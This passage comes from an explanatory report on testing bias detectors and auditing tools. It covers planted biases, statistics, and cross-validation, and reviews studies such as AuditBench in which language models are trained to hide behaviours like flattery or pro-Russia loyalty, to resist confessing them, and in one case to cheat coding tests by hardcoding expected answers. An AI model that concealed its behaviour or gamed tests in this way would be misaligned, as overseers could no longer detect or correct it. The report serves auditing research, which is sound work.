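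The simplest negative control is a dataset from the same generator with every bias set to zero. Harder controls look suspicious but don't contain the planted bias. A good one is a dataset from which most of the women have been randomly removed, because the women who remain are still typical and the model treats them fairly. A detector may reasonably report that the dataset contains few women, but the tester should count a report that the decisions disadvantage them as a false alarm. A dataset with measurement bias on salary can also serve as a control when the model sees the applicant's sex.

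To confirm that a model learned the planted bias, the tester can draw a large new sample from the generator after training and compare the model's decisions for the two groups. With 50,000 people in each group, this estimates the gap in approval rates to within about 0.6 percentage points. If the gap in a supposedly biased case is no larger than in the controls, the tester has to remove or relabel the case before running the detector. Doing so afterwards would allow the tester to discard the detector's mistakes.

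A bias planted in the decision rule takes effect without any training. Baumann's version subtracts a fixed amount from one group's predictions or decisions. For a yes-or-no loan decision, the tester could require a higher score from women than from men. The tester still needs to check that this changes some decisions, because it has no effect if no woman's score lies between the two thresholds.

Blinding matters because most detectors leave choices to the operator, such as which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap to report. An operator who knows that a case is biased can try measures until one shows the bias. One person should therefore build the cases and keep the answer key, while another runs the detector with settings fixed in advance. The operator also should not know what share of the cases is biased, because that would make the last few verdicts easy to guess.

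### Detectors tested on biased classifiers

Testers can also write the bias directly into a classifier instead of planting it in data. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) does this to evaluate a detector of bias against individuals. For each person, the detector finds a neighbourhood of the K most similar people and compares how often the classifier gives the favourable answer to those in the protected group and to the rest. It treats a gap as an argument that there is bias, but weakens that argument if the neighbourhood is too small, leaves out people who belong in it, or consists almost entirely of one group.

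Ayoobi and colleagues built three classifiers for a standard set of US census records. One gives the unfavourable answer to every woman and the favourable answer to everyone else. Another gives the unfavourable answer to all Black women. The third has a local bias. It takes the results of an ordinary trained model and changes a woman's result to unfavourable if that model already disadvantaged women among people like her. They tested the detector on randomly chosen people and compared it with an older one, IRB. The table gives the share of biased cases that each detector found.

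| Planted bias | Neighbours | New detector | IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against all women | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Against all women | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Against Black women | 50 | 96% | 0% |
| Against Black women | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Local, against women | 50 | 100% | 44% |
| Local, against women | 200 | 100% | 22% |

IRB failed on Black women because it tests for bias against single features, such as being a woman, and this classifier's bias depends on a combination of two. A test set without combined biases would have shown the two detectors performing equally well on the globally biased models.

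The new detector's perfect results are less impressive because the tests were easy. The rule that planted the local bias uses the same definition of a disadvantaged neighbourhood as the detector, so the detector was almost bound to find it. A fairer test would plant the bias by an unrelated rule, such as refusing women in certain occupations. The global biases are also extreme. No member of the affected group gets a favourable result, whereas the bank's detector might have to detect a difference between 53% and 37%.

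The test on Black women also seems to have had no negative controls, meaning cases without the bias. IRB's overall accuracy there was zero, so it can't have correctly judged any case unbiased. The new detector's accuracy and the share of biased cases it found were both 96%, as they would be if every case was biased. If so, its precision (the share of its flags that were right) had to be the reported 100%, because no flag could have been false.

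Ayoobi and colleagues then tested their detector on models without a planted bias. In a model trained on COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records, it found bias against 77 African-American individuals, while IRB found bias against two. They note that this comparison had no ground truth. The higher count agrees with earlier research on COMPAS, but it could come from greater sensitivity, more false alarms, or both.

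### Grading how severe a bias is

Some detectors also report how severe a bias is, so testing them requires an answer key that includes severity levels. BiasInspector, a system in which language models plan and run statistical tests on a dataset, assigns one of five levels from "most balanced" to "most biased". Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BIASINSPECTOR*, evaluated it on 100 tasks from five real datasets. A task might be to check whether one category of people dominates a dataset, or whether an outcome is correlated with a demographic feature.

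The answer key came from five scripts for each type of task, each of which computes a different measure and converts it to a level. Li and colleagues made synthetic datasets with known degrees of bias and adjusted the scripts until they gave the right levels. They then ran the scripts on the real data and used the highest of the five levels as the correct answer. Each of the system's answers earned a score of

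similarity = 1 − |reported level − reference level| ÷ 4

BiasInspector averaged 77.5% with GPT-4o as its language model. A version with one agent instead of two scored 76.5%, a general-purpose agent with the same tools scored 67.7%, and an agent with almost no tools scored 60.6%.

The accuracy of up to 78% reported in the paper's summary is a measure of similarity, not the share of answers that were right. A similarity of 77.5% corresponds to an average error of 0.9 levels on a five-level scale. If the reference levels were evenly spread, a program that always chose the middle level would score 70%. Li and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the score reflects skill.

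Taking the highest level also inflates the reference. If each of the five scripts independently gives too high a level for 10% of balanced datasets, at least one will be too high for 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵), and a detector that correctly reports balance will lose points each time. The scripts also closely resemble BiasInspector's own tools, so a high score partly shows that the system ran the expected calculations. A better test would have been to give the system the synthetic datasets Li and colleagues already had, whose degree of bias they had set themselves.

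### Planted cues that nobody is looking for

Researchers can also test explainers with planted flaws, as Adebayo and colleagues did in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using medical X-rays among other images. They added an artefact, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to the training images of one class, and verified that the resulting classifiers relied on it. They then asked whether explanations would alert someone who didn't know what the artefact was.

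Finding a bias nobody suspects is a harder test than checking whether a heatmap highlights a known artefact, such as a tag on an X-ray. If a hospital suspects the tag, it can add it to other X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes, without using an explainer. Otherwise, it will mostly look at explanations of ordinary images, which don't contain the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared explanations for flawed and sound classifiers on ordinary images, and checked for false alarms by running sound classifiers on images with the artefact.

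The tests covered attributions, explanations based on visual concepts, and methods that list the training examples that most influenced a prediction. None was effective when the artefact was unknown, and the blur was especially hard to find. A heatmap can highlight a tag, but a blur covers the whole background, so there is no specific location to highlight. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a classifier relied on an artefact when it didn't.

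The bank's data could contain something similar. If one branch rounds incomes to the nearest thousand and its customers often default, the network might learn to treat round incomes as a sign of default. An attribution would highlight "income", which looks reasonable. To test whether its explainer could expose such a flaw, the bank would have to plant one and give the explanations to analysts who don't know about it. Researchers have since extended this kind of blind test to language models with planted behaviours.

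### How many cases and how many people

Good results on planted cases can still mean that many of the detector's flags are false. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and that one real system in ten is biased. Among 1,000 systems, it flags 90 of the 100 biased ones and also 90 of the 900 clean ones, so half of its flags are false. In general,

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

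where p is the share of systems that are biased. In a test set with equal numbers of biased and clean cases, 90% of the same detector's flags would be right. A tester should therefore report sensitivity and specificity, and let users work out the reliability of a flag from their own estimate of p. If biased systems are rare, specificity matters most. Raising it to 99% in this example would make 91% of the flags right.

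Estimating specificity takes more clean cases than many tests include. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 12 negative controls. If its true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)¹². This stays above 5% until f reaches

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

so the perfect result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22%. At that rate, with one biased system in ten and a sensitivity of 90%, only 31% of flags would be right. The tester would need 59 clean cases without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. The cases also have to differ from one another in ways that matter. Running the generator 59 times with the same settings tests the detector on 59 random samples of a single situation.

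Each case must also contain enough people for the bias to be visible. Suppose the detector uses a standard significance test at the 5% level, and the planted bias gives selection rates of 50% and 40%, a ratio of exactly 0.80. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 390

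Here 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With only 100 people in each group, that chance falls to about 30%, so a tester would record many misses that no detector of this kind could have avoided. Smaller gaps need far more data. For example, telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,565 people per group.

### From planted cases to real ones

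A detector that misses a strong planted bias will probably miss similar real ones. It is harder to generalise from success, because real biases may be weaker, harder to isolate or of a kind nobody thought to plant.

The most direct recent evidence concerns artificial test material for language models. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) measures how a model's judgement of a sentence changes when only the name in it changes. A typical sentence reports that a country's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The right label is "not credible" whichever country is named, so if the model is more lenient towards Sweden than Algeria, the name must be the cause.

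GPT-5.1 wrote the test sentences. To check whether these sentences give the same results as natural text, Elbouanani and colleagues also measured the biases on news articles, social media posts, financial texts and fact-checked statements. The correlations between the two sets of bias scores, for two versions of Llama-3-70B in three languages, ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 and were mostly above 0.85, so a name that did well in the artificial sentences usually did well in natural text too.

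This is good evidence that artificial text can be used to rank names by how a model treats them. It doesn't establish that the biases are equally large in artificial and natural text. If every effect were half as large in natural sentences, the correlation could still be perfect, but a detector with a fixed threshold might find nothing. The scoring also hides such differences, because it divides each effect by the typical variation between names in the same sentence. In addition, GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the natural text to remove details such as gender. Because the biases were the models' own, the study supports using artificial inputs to measure existing biases but doesn't show whether a planted bias behaves like one that a model picked up in training.

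Hiring data show how a detector can fail on real cases. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a Stanford-led study, examined the decisions of a screening tool that many employers had bought from one vendor. The data came from Pymetrics, whose tool uses online games, and covered about 4 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, as Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* explains. About one position in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about one in twenty showed it against Asian applicants.

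Many candidates applied for these positions. Mondaq's *New Stanford study reveals bias in AI hiring tools* puts the share affected at 26% for Black applicants and 15% for Asian applicants. The 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions where the tool's results met the definition of adverse impact, and DirectEmployers (2026) cautions against reading it as the share of Black applicants who suffered discrimination.

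An audit that combines all the positions can miss these disparities, as a small example shows.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Position 2 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 0.91 |

The combined ratio passes the four-fifths rule, even though the tool recommended Black applicants for the first position at little more than half the rate of white applicants. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers found that New York City, in the guidance for its hiring law, appears to tell auditors to combine data this way, across positions and across employers.

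Auditing each position separately can produce false alarms, because positions with few applicants often have low ratios by chance. If a tool recommends half of each group and a position attracts 50 applicants from each, the ratio will fall below 0.80 against a given group about 13% of the time. With 390 applicants from each group, this happens about 0.1% of the time. An audit by position therefore needs a significance test or a minimum number of applicants, and it will provide little evidence about positions that few people apply for.

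The bank can test for this failure before relying on a detector. A detector that uses only the combined figures will get full marks if the bank plants the same bias in every branch. The bank should therefore also plant a bias in only one large branch and require the detector to name that branch.

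## Testing tools on language models with planted behaviours

A language model may behave badly only in certain conversations, and comparing selection rates won't reveal this. To find out which tools can, researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour that it doesn't disclose when asked. They then give a tool to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is. The investigator is usually an agent (a second language model that carries out many steps by itself), because people can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. The tool's value is how much more often the agent names the behaviour with the tool than without it.

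### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) released 56 such models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user, while others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, then trained the models in two ways not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

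The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it wrote ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration was run 16 times on each target model, which made 896 runs per configuration.

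| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Replies with a preset opening, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
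| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a question. Text completion helped only when a helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran the target on them and passed the results to the agent. Steering towards honesty shifts the target's internal activity while it writes, along the direction that separates honest from dishonest answers. It was the only tool that made results worse on every type of target.

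The 58% success rate is not the share of guesses that were right. An agent that listed ten common faults without questioning the target would sometimes succeed, so the improvement over ordinary chat is more informative than the rate itself. The benchmark has no negative controls, so it can't measure how often a tool leads an agent to report a fault in a sound model. Twelve of the 56 models had already been used to develop the tools.

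There were many runs, but they covered only 14 behaviours, so the results are less general than they look. With the conversation summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified a strong concern about animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. A benchmark with a different mix of behaviours could rank the tools differently.

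### Why informative tools may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigation. They gave each tool's output directly to a model and asked it for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well in this simpler test didn't help the agent in its investigations.

One reason is that the agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When agents did use a tool, they often gave it poor inputs, which explains why the helper model made such a difference.

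Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Agents that read the conversation summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that only had chat, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads.

Even relevant evidence may not lead an agent to the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features in the target's internal activity for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The same tool worked better on a model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, where it found features related to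 regulation and criticism of government. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with that tool, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone.

These scores therefore measure how well a tool works for one agent. A stronger agent or an experienced human auditor might make better use of the tools that Claude Haiku 4.5 neglected, so an organisation should test a tool with the people or agents who will use it.

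### How the planting method changes the result

Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours by training models on either conversations that display the behaviour or documents that describe it. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than ordinary chat.

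The best tool, text completion with a helper model, did much better on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents than on models that had learned it from conversations. It scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained groups. All four groups are the same size, so its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. A likely cause is that the tool has the target continue raw text, and the documents were raw text about the planted behaviour. A model that picked up a bias from ordinary data would probably never have read a description of that bias, so the tool might do much worse on it.

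Part of the difference between groups could arise because one method plants a stronger behaviour than another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. The researchers planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models, using seven training methods. They adjusted the methods until each quirk appeared about equally often in nearly all of its versions. Four tools that read or steer internal activity still gave very different results across versions of the same quirk.

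The method that left the most detectable quirk varied with the quirk, the tool and the model. A more consistent pattern was that the tools were often worse at finding the quirk when Szablewski and colleagues mixed it into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. Scores from models with behaviours added afterwards may therefore overstate how well the tools would find real faults.

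### Checking the plant before testing the tool

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect a tool's score. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, recommend checking each planted model (researchers call it a "model organism") against the original. Their own examples have demographic biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Suppose the bank trains a language model to recommend smaller loans for women, so that it can test an auditing tool. Its checks might look like this:

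| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The behaviour appears | How often the model recommends a smaller loan when the applicant is a woman |
| It depends on the intended trigger | How often it does so when the same application comes from a man |
| The model is still capable | Scores on tests of knowledge and conversation, compared with the original model's |
| Its output is natural | Whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original's, and whether its internal activity gives the bias away |

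Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers also retrained 80 models from another collection using a less damaging method, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. These are correlations, but they suggest that damage can make a tool look worse than it is. Obvious traces of the training in a model's internal activity can make a tool look better than it is.

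A more basic problem is a planted behaviour that hardly appears. In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reported screening 13 AuditBench models before using them. They had registered two criteria in advance:

- The model shows its stated behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts that should trigger it.
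- The 95% confidence interval for the difference between this rate and the ordinary model's rate lies entirely above 20 percentage points.

Only seven of the 13 models passed, and those that failed included the ones trained for flattery, for self-promotion and for loyalty to Russia. The second criterion matters for a behaviour like flattery, which ordinary models also show. Kane and colleagues screened versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. AuditBench's main scores come from the Llama versions, so this result doesn't directly undermine them. Sheshadri and colleagues applied a weaker requirement to the Llama versions, that each show its behaviour more than the untrained model did, and all of them met it.

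If a model doesn't show the behaviour that was meant to be planted in it, a tool that correctly finds nothing is scored as having missed it. Suppose one tool finds 80% of the behaviours that were successfully planted and another finds 60%, but only seven of the 13 were successfully planted. The tools would score about 43% and 32%, so both would look worse than they are, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 11. An agent that guesses "flattery" for every model could also get credit for finding flattery in a model that doesn't show it.

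### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid planting by studying odd behaviour that models already have. Their method, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Run the target model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have another model flag unexpected behaviour in the responses.
3. Have an agent look for the cause by editing the prompt, running the target another 30 times and measuring how often the behaviour now occurs.
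4. Have a judge assess whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a piece of code produces numbers from 2 to 9, when it produces numbers from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled it.

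Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not the written explanations. They turn these effects into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out the cases in between, which prevents most labelling errors due to chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, 30 responses to each version would show a change of 50 points less than once in a thousand tries.

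A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also use a tool that reads the target's internal activity. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for 1,294 claims about Gemma were as follows:

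| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's internal activity, and a natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in words. Neither these tools nor the sparse autoencoder helped any of the predictors. The tools' output almost always described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever described a link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly named the feature as the cause for only three of the 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour.

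The autoencoder's output was sometimes misleading. Gemma once looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned, because it had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt. The output described a list of famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that planted behaviours are easier for such tools because narrow training leaves a concept active that the prompt doesn't explain. An investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural behaviour often has its cause in the prompt, as with "max" and "min", so nothing seems out of place.

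The argument is plausible but overstates the contrast with planted models. In AuditBench, tools that read or steer internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training against confession. The two tests also require different skills. An AuditBench agent has to work out for itself what the behaviour is, while a CHIVE predictor judges a hypothesis that someone else proposed. A tool that is good at suggesting hypotheses could therefore fail the CHIVE test and still be useful.

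Karvonen and colleagues reply that thinking of hypotheses is rarely the hard part. They took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and gave two older models only a description of the behaviour. For every case, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But four cases is a small sample, and researchers who already know the cause of a fault may find it harder to describe the fault neutrally.

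CHIVE is limited to behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and anyone who can run the model could make that edit without a tool. Tools matter most when no such experiment is possible, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. A tool's failure on CHIVE's easier cases suggests that it would also fail on these harder ones, but this evidence is indirect.

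### When a model explains its own answers

Users can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. To test whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change what they did, and trained each on the same data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier studies have reached mixed results.

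In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such an explanation can be unfaithful. An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. Their example of incompleteness comes from earlier research in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason.

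One measure, causal concept faithfulness, compares two numbers for each concept in a question:

effect = how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes

implied effect = share of explanations that credit the concept

The score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and their implied effects. In the nursing example, the share of answers favouring the older applicant rises from 26% to 70%, so gender has an effect of 0.44 and an implied effect of 0. Unsound explanations can still get a high score. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the explanations cite them 100%, 90% and 80% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, although 80% of the explanations cite a concept that had no effect.

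Another approach is to test whether the explanation helps a predictor. The predictor sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a related one, with and without the explanation. The normalized simulatability gain is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, which means errors fell by 30%. A negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor.

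The results depend strongly on the questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 0.11 to 0.365 for every model tested. Luo and colleagues found gains of 0.006 to 0.102 for three models on questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. The gains were negative on another set, which was unusually likely to produce incomplete explanations because it contained only questions where a misleading hint had already changed the model's answer.

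### Planted hints

Hints give testers a known influence without any training. The tester adds a sentence to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user prefers one of the options. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, which always favours an option that the model didn't choose without the hint. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. The score is the share of these switches in which the explanation gives the hint as a reason, and some versions correct for switches that would have happened by chance. *Lie to Me* (2026) evaluates two reasoning models with six types of hint.

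Luo and colleagues used hints to test a remedy that changes a model's answer to match its explanation, instead of the reverse. A helper model deletes every part of the question that the explanation didn't identify as influencing the answer, and the target model then answers the shortened question. They compared this method with telling the target to ignore the user's opinion.

| Measure and model | Untreated | Told to ignore opinions | Uncredited material removed |
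|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the hint, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1 |
| Credits the hint, Gemma-4-12B | 0.120 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Causal concept faithfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Causal concept faithfulness, Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| Simulatability gain, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |
| Simulatability gain, Gemma-4-12B | −0.190 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

The method guarantees the two perfect scores, so they are not evidence that the remedy works. It deletes every hint that the explanation didn't credit, so any hint that still changes the answer must be one the explanation credited. The correlations rise for much the same reason, since a deleted hint neither affects the answer nor gets mentioned. The simulatability gain is more independent evidence, but its 95% intervals are 0.00 to 0.47 for Qwen and 0.00 to 0.33 for Gemma.

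The remedy had less effect on the questions about stereotypes. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation rose only from 0.780 to 0.786, because the model's explanations attributed its answer to different concepts each time it answered the same question.

The instruction to ignore opinions improved two of the measures and made the third worse. A tester who only counted mentions of the hint would have concluded that the instruction made explanations less faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues against relying on this count because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In Luo and colleagues' terms, such an explanation is incomplete, but everything it cites may have influenced the answer. A mention doesn't prove influence either, since an explanation may mention the hint only to reject it.

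Good results on hints may also not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Luo and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of the stereotype questions.

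More generally, measures of whether self-explanations are faithful can conflict. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two such measures to four models and found that they classified about half of the explanations differently. Some of this conflict may come from the cut-offs, because the paper labelled only the top quarter of explanations as faithful on one measure, while the other had its own pass rule. If the second measure passed three quarters of the explanations, the two would differ on at least half, even if they ranked the explanations identically.

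The bank can avoid much of this uncertainty when it already suspects that a particular factor influences the model. If its language model recommends loan amounts, the bank can change the applicant's sex in a sample of applications and run each version 30 times. It can then compare how much the recommendations shift with how often the explanations mention sex. If the shift is large and the explanations never mention sex, they are incomplete, even if the model scores well on a general measure of faithfulness.

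## Splitting the data and checking the labels for governance tools

Developers usually adjust a tool until it works on the cases they have, so its score on those cases overstates how well it will work on new ones. AuditBench has this problem on a small scale, because its developers used 12 of the 56 models to build the tools. The risk is greater for governance tools, such as compliance checkers and programs that restrict what an AI agent may do. Experts have to label every test case, so a test set may contain only a few dozen. Cross-validation uses every case for both development and testing, but in separate rounds.

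Suppose the bank wants to test a compliance tool on 200 questionnaire answers, ten about each of its 20 AI systems. Experts have marked the answers that reveal a gap, such as a missing control. The tool gives each answer a score and reports a gap if the score is above a threshold, which the bank can adjust.

### Cross-validation step by step

With five folds, the bank would

1. divide the 200 answers into five folds of 40,
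2. set the first fold aside and develop the tool on the other 160 answers,
3. freeze the tool, run it on the first fold and record its verdicts,
4. start again from scratch for each of the other four folds, and
5. compare all 200 verdicts with the experts' labels.

Every verdict then comes from a version of the tool that had no access to the answer it judged. The result applies to the procedure for building the tool, because the five versions differ slightly from one another and from the one the bank will use.

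Starting from scratch means repeating every step that learns from data. *RATION* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may access, sorts users' requests into categories and writes an access policy for each category. In its five-fold test, it rebuilds both the categories and the policies for each test fold, using only the other four folds. If it had built the categories once from all the requests, the test requests would have influenced the system being tested.

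Testers often stratify the folds, giving each one a similar mix of labels. Small datasets can't always be split this way. For example, one dataset in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) has 41 solutions to mathematics problems, and only four are fully correct, so five folds can't each contain a fully correct one.

### Which cases must stay together

If the bank assigns its answers to folds at random, a typical test answer will have about seven of the nine other answers about the same system in the training folds. The team behind a system tends to repeat its own phrases. The tool could learn that "see the operations manual" signals a gap, because it does for one system, and then score well by recognising the phrase in the test fold, even though it may not signal a gap in another team's answers. When information about the test cases reaches the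 training data like this, it is called leakage.

The remedy is grouped cross-validation, which assigns whole groups of related cases to folds.

| Test material | What must stay in one fold |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | All answers about one system, or from one organisation |
| Prompts written from templates | All prompts from the same template |
| Planted biases | All variants of one bias, at every strength, with their matched controls |
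| Sentences from contracts | All sentences of one contract |

*Governance Controls for AI-Generated Test Artifacts in Autonomous Software Testing* (Bajaj and Khetan, 2026) describes a governance framework for software testing, using defect data from several projects. The natural group to use when splitting the data would be the project.

Keeping related examples in the same fold can make an apparent result disappear. *GRADE* (2026) describes a method for predicting whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. On 600 attempts at 35 tasks, the method seemed to improve the predictions by 0.085. When all attempts at the same task stayed in one fold, the change was −0.011, with an interval that included zero.

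A control test can also expose leakage. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), classifiers scored close to the maximum even in a control with nothing relevant to learn. Identical and nearly identical data points were on both sides of the split, so the classifiers could match each test point to its copy. Keeping each point and its copies in the same fold removed the leak.

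Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, look for the same problem in tests of a program that detects malicious prompts. They run cross-validation twice, once splitting the samples individually and once keeping near-copies and pieces of the same prompt together, and call the difference in scores the leakage premium. They point out that a premium near zero is uninformative if the data contain no such related samples, because the two splits are then equivalent.

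Grouping doesn't always change the result. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that 68% of their test cases shared a legal rule with the training data. Restricting the test to cases whose rules were not in the training data barely affected the score (0.962 and 0.956, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

The right group depends on how the bank will use the tool. If the tool will check new answers about the same 20 systems, the bank can reasonably test it on new answers about those systems. If the tool will check systems the bank hasn't bought yet, the bank has to hold out whole systems. When one supplier wrote the answers for several systems, the bank should hold those systems out together.

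### Tuning inside the training folds

The bank must also choose the threshold without using the test fold. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the tool on 100 test cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. Their measured scores will differ by chance, and if their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 79% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the tool's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

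Nested cross-validation prevents this by running a second, smaller cross-validation inside each training set. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing between statistical models this way. It divides the concepts in its data into five outer folds. For each outer fold, it divides the remaining concepts into four inner folds, then fits every candidate model on three of them and scores it on the fourth, in rotation, so the outer fold doesn't affect the scores. Both levels keep each concept in a single fold, because grouping by concept only in the outer folds would let leakage influence the choice of model.

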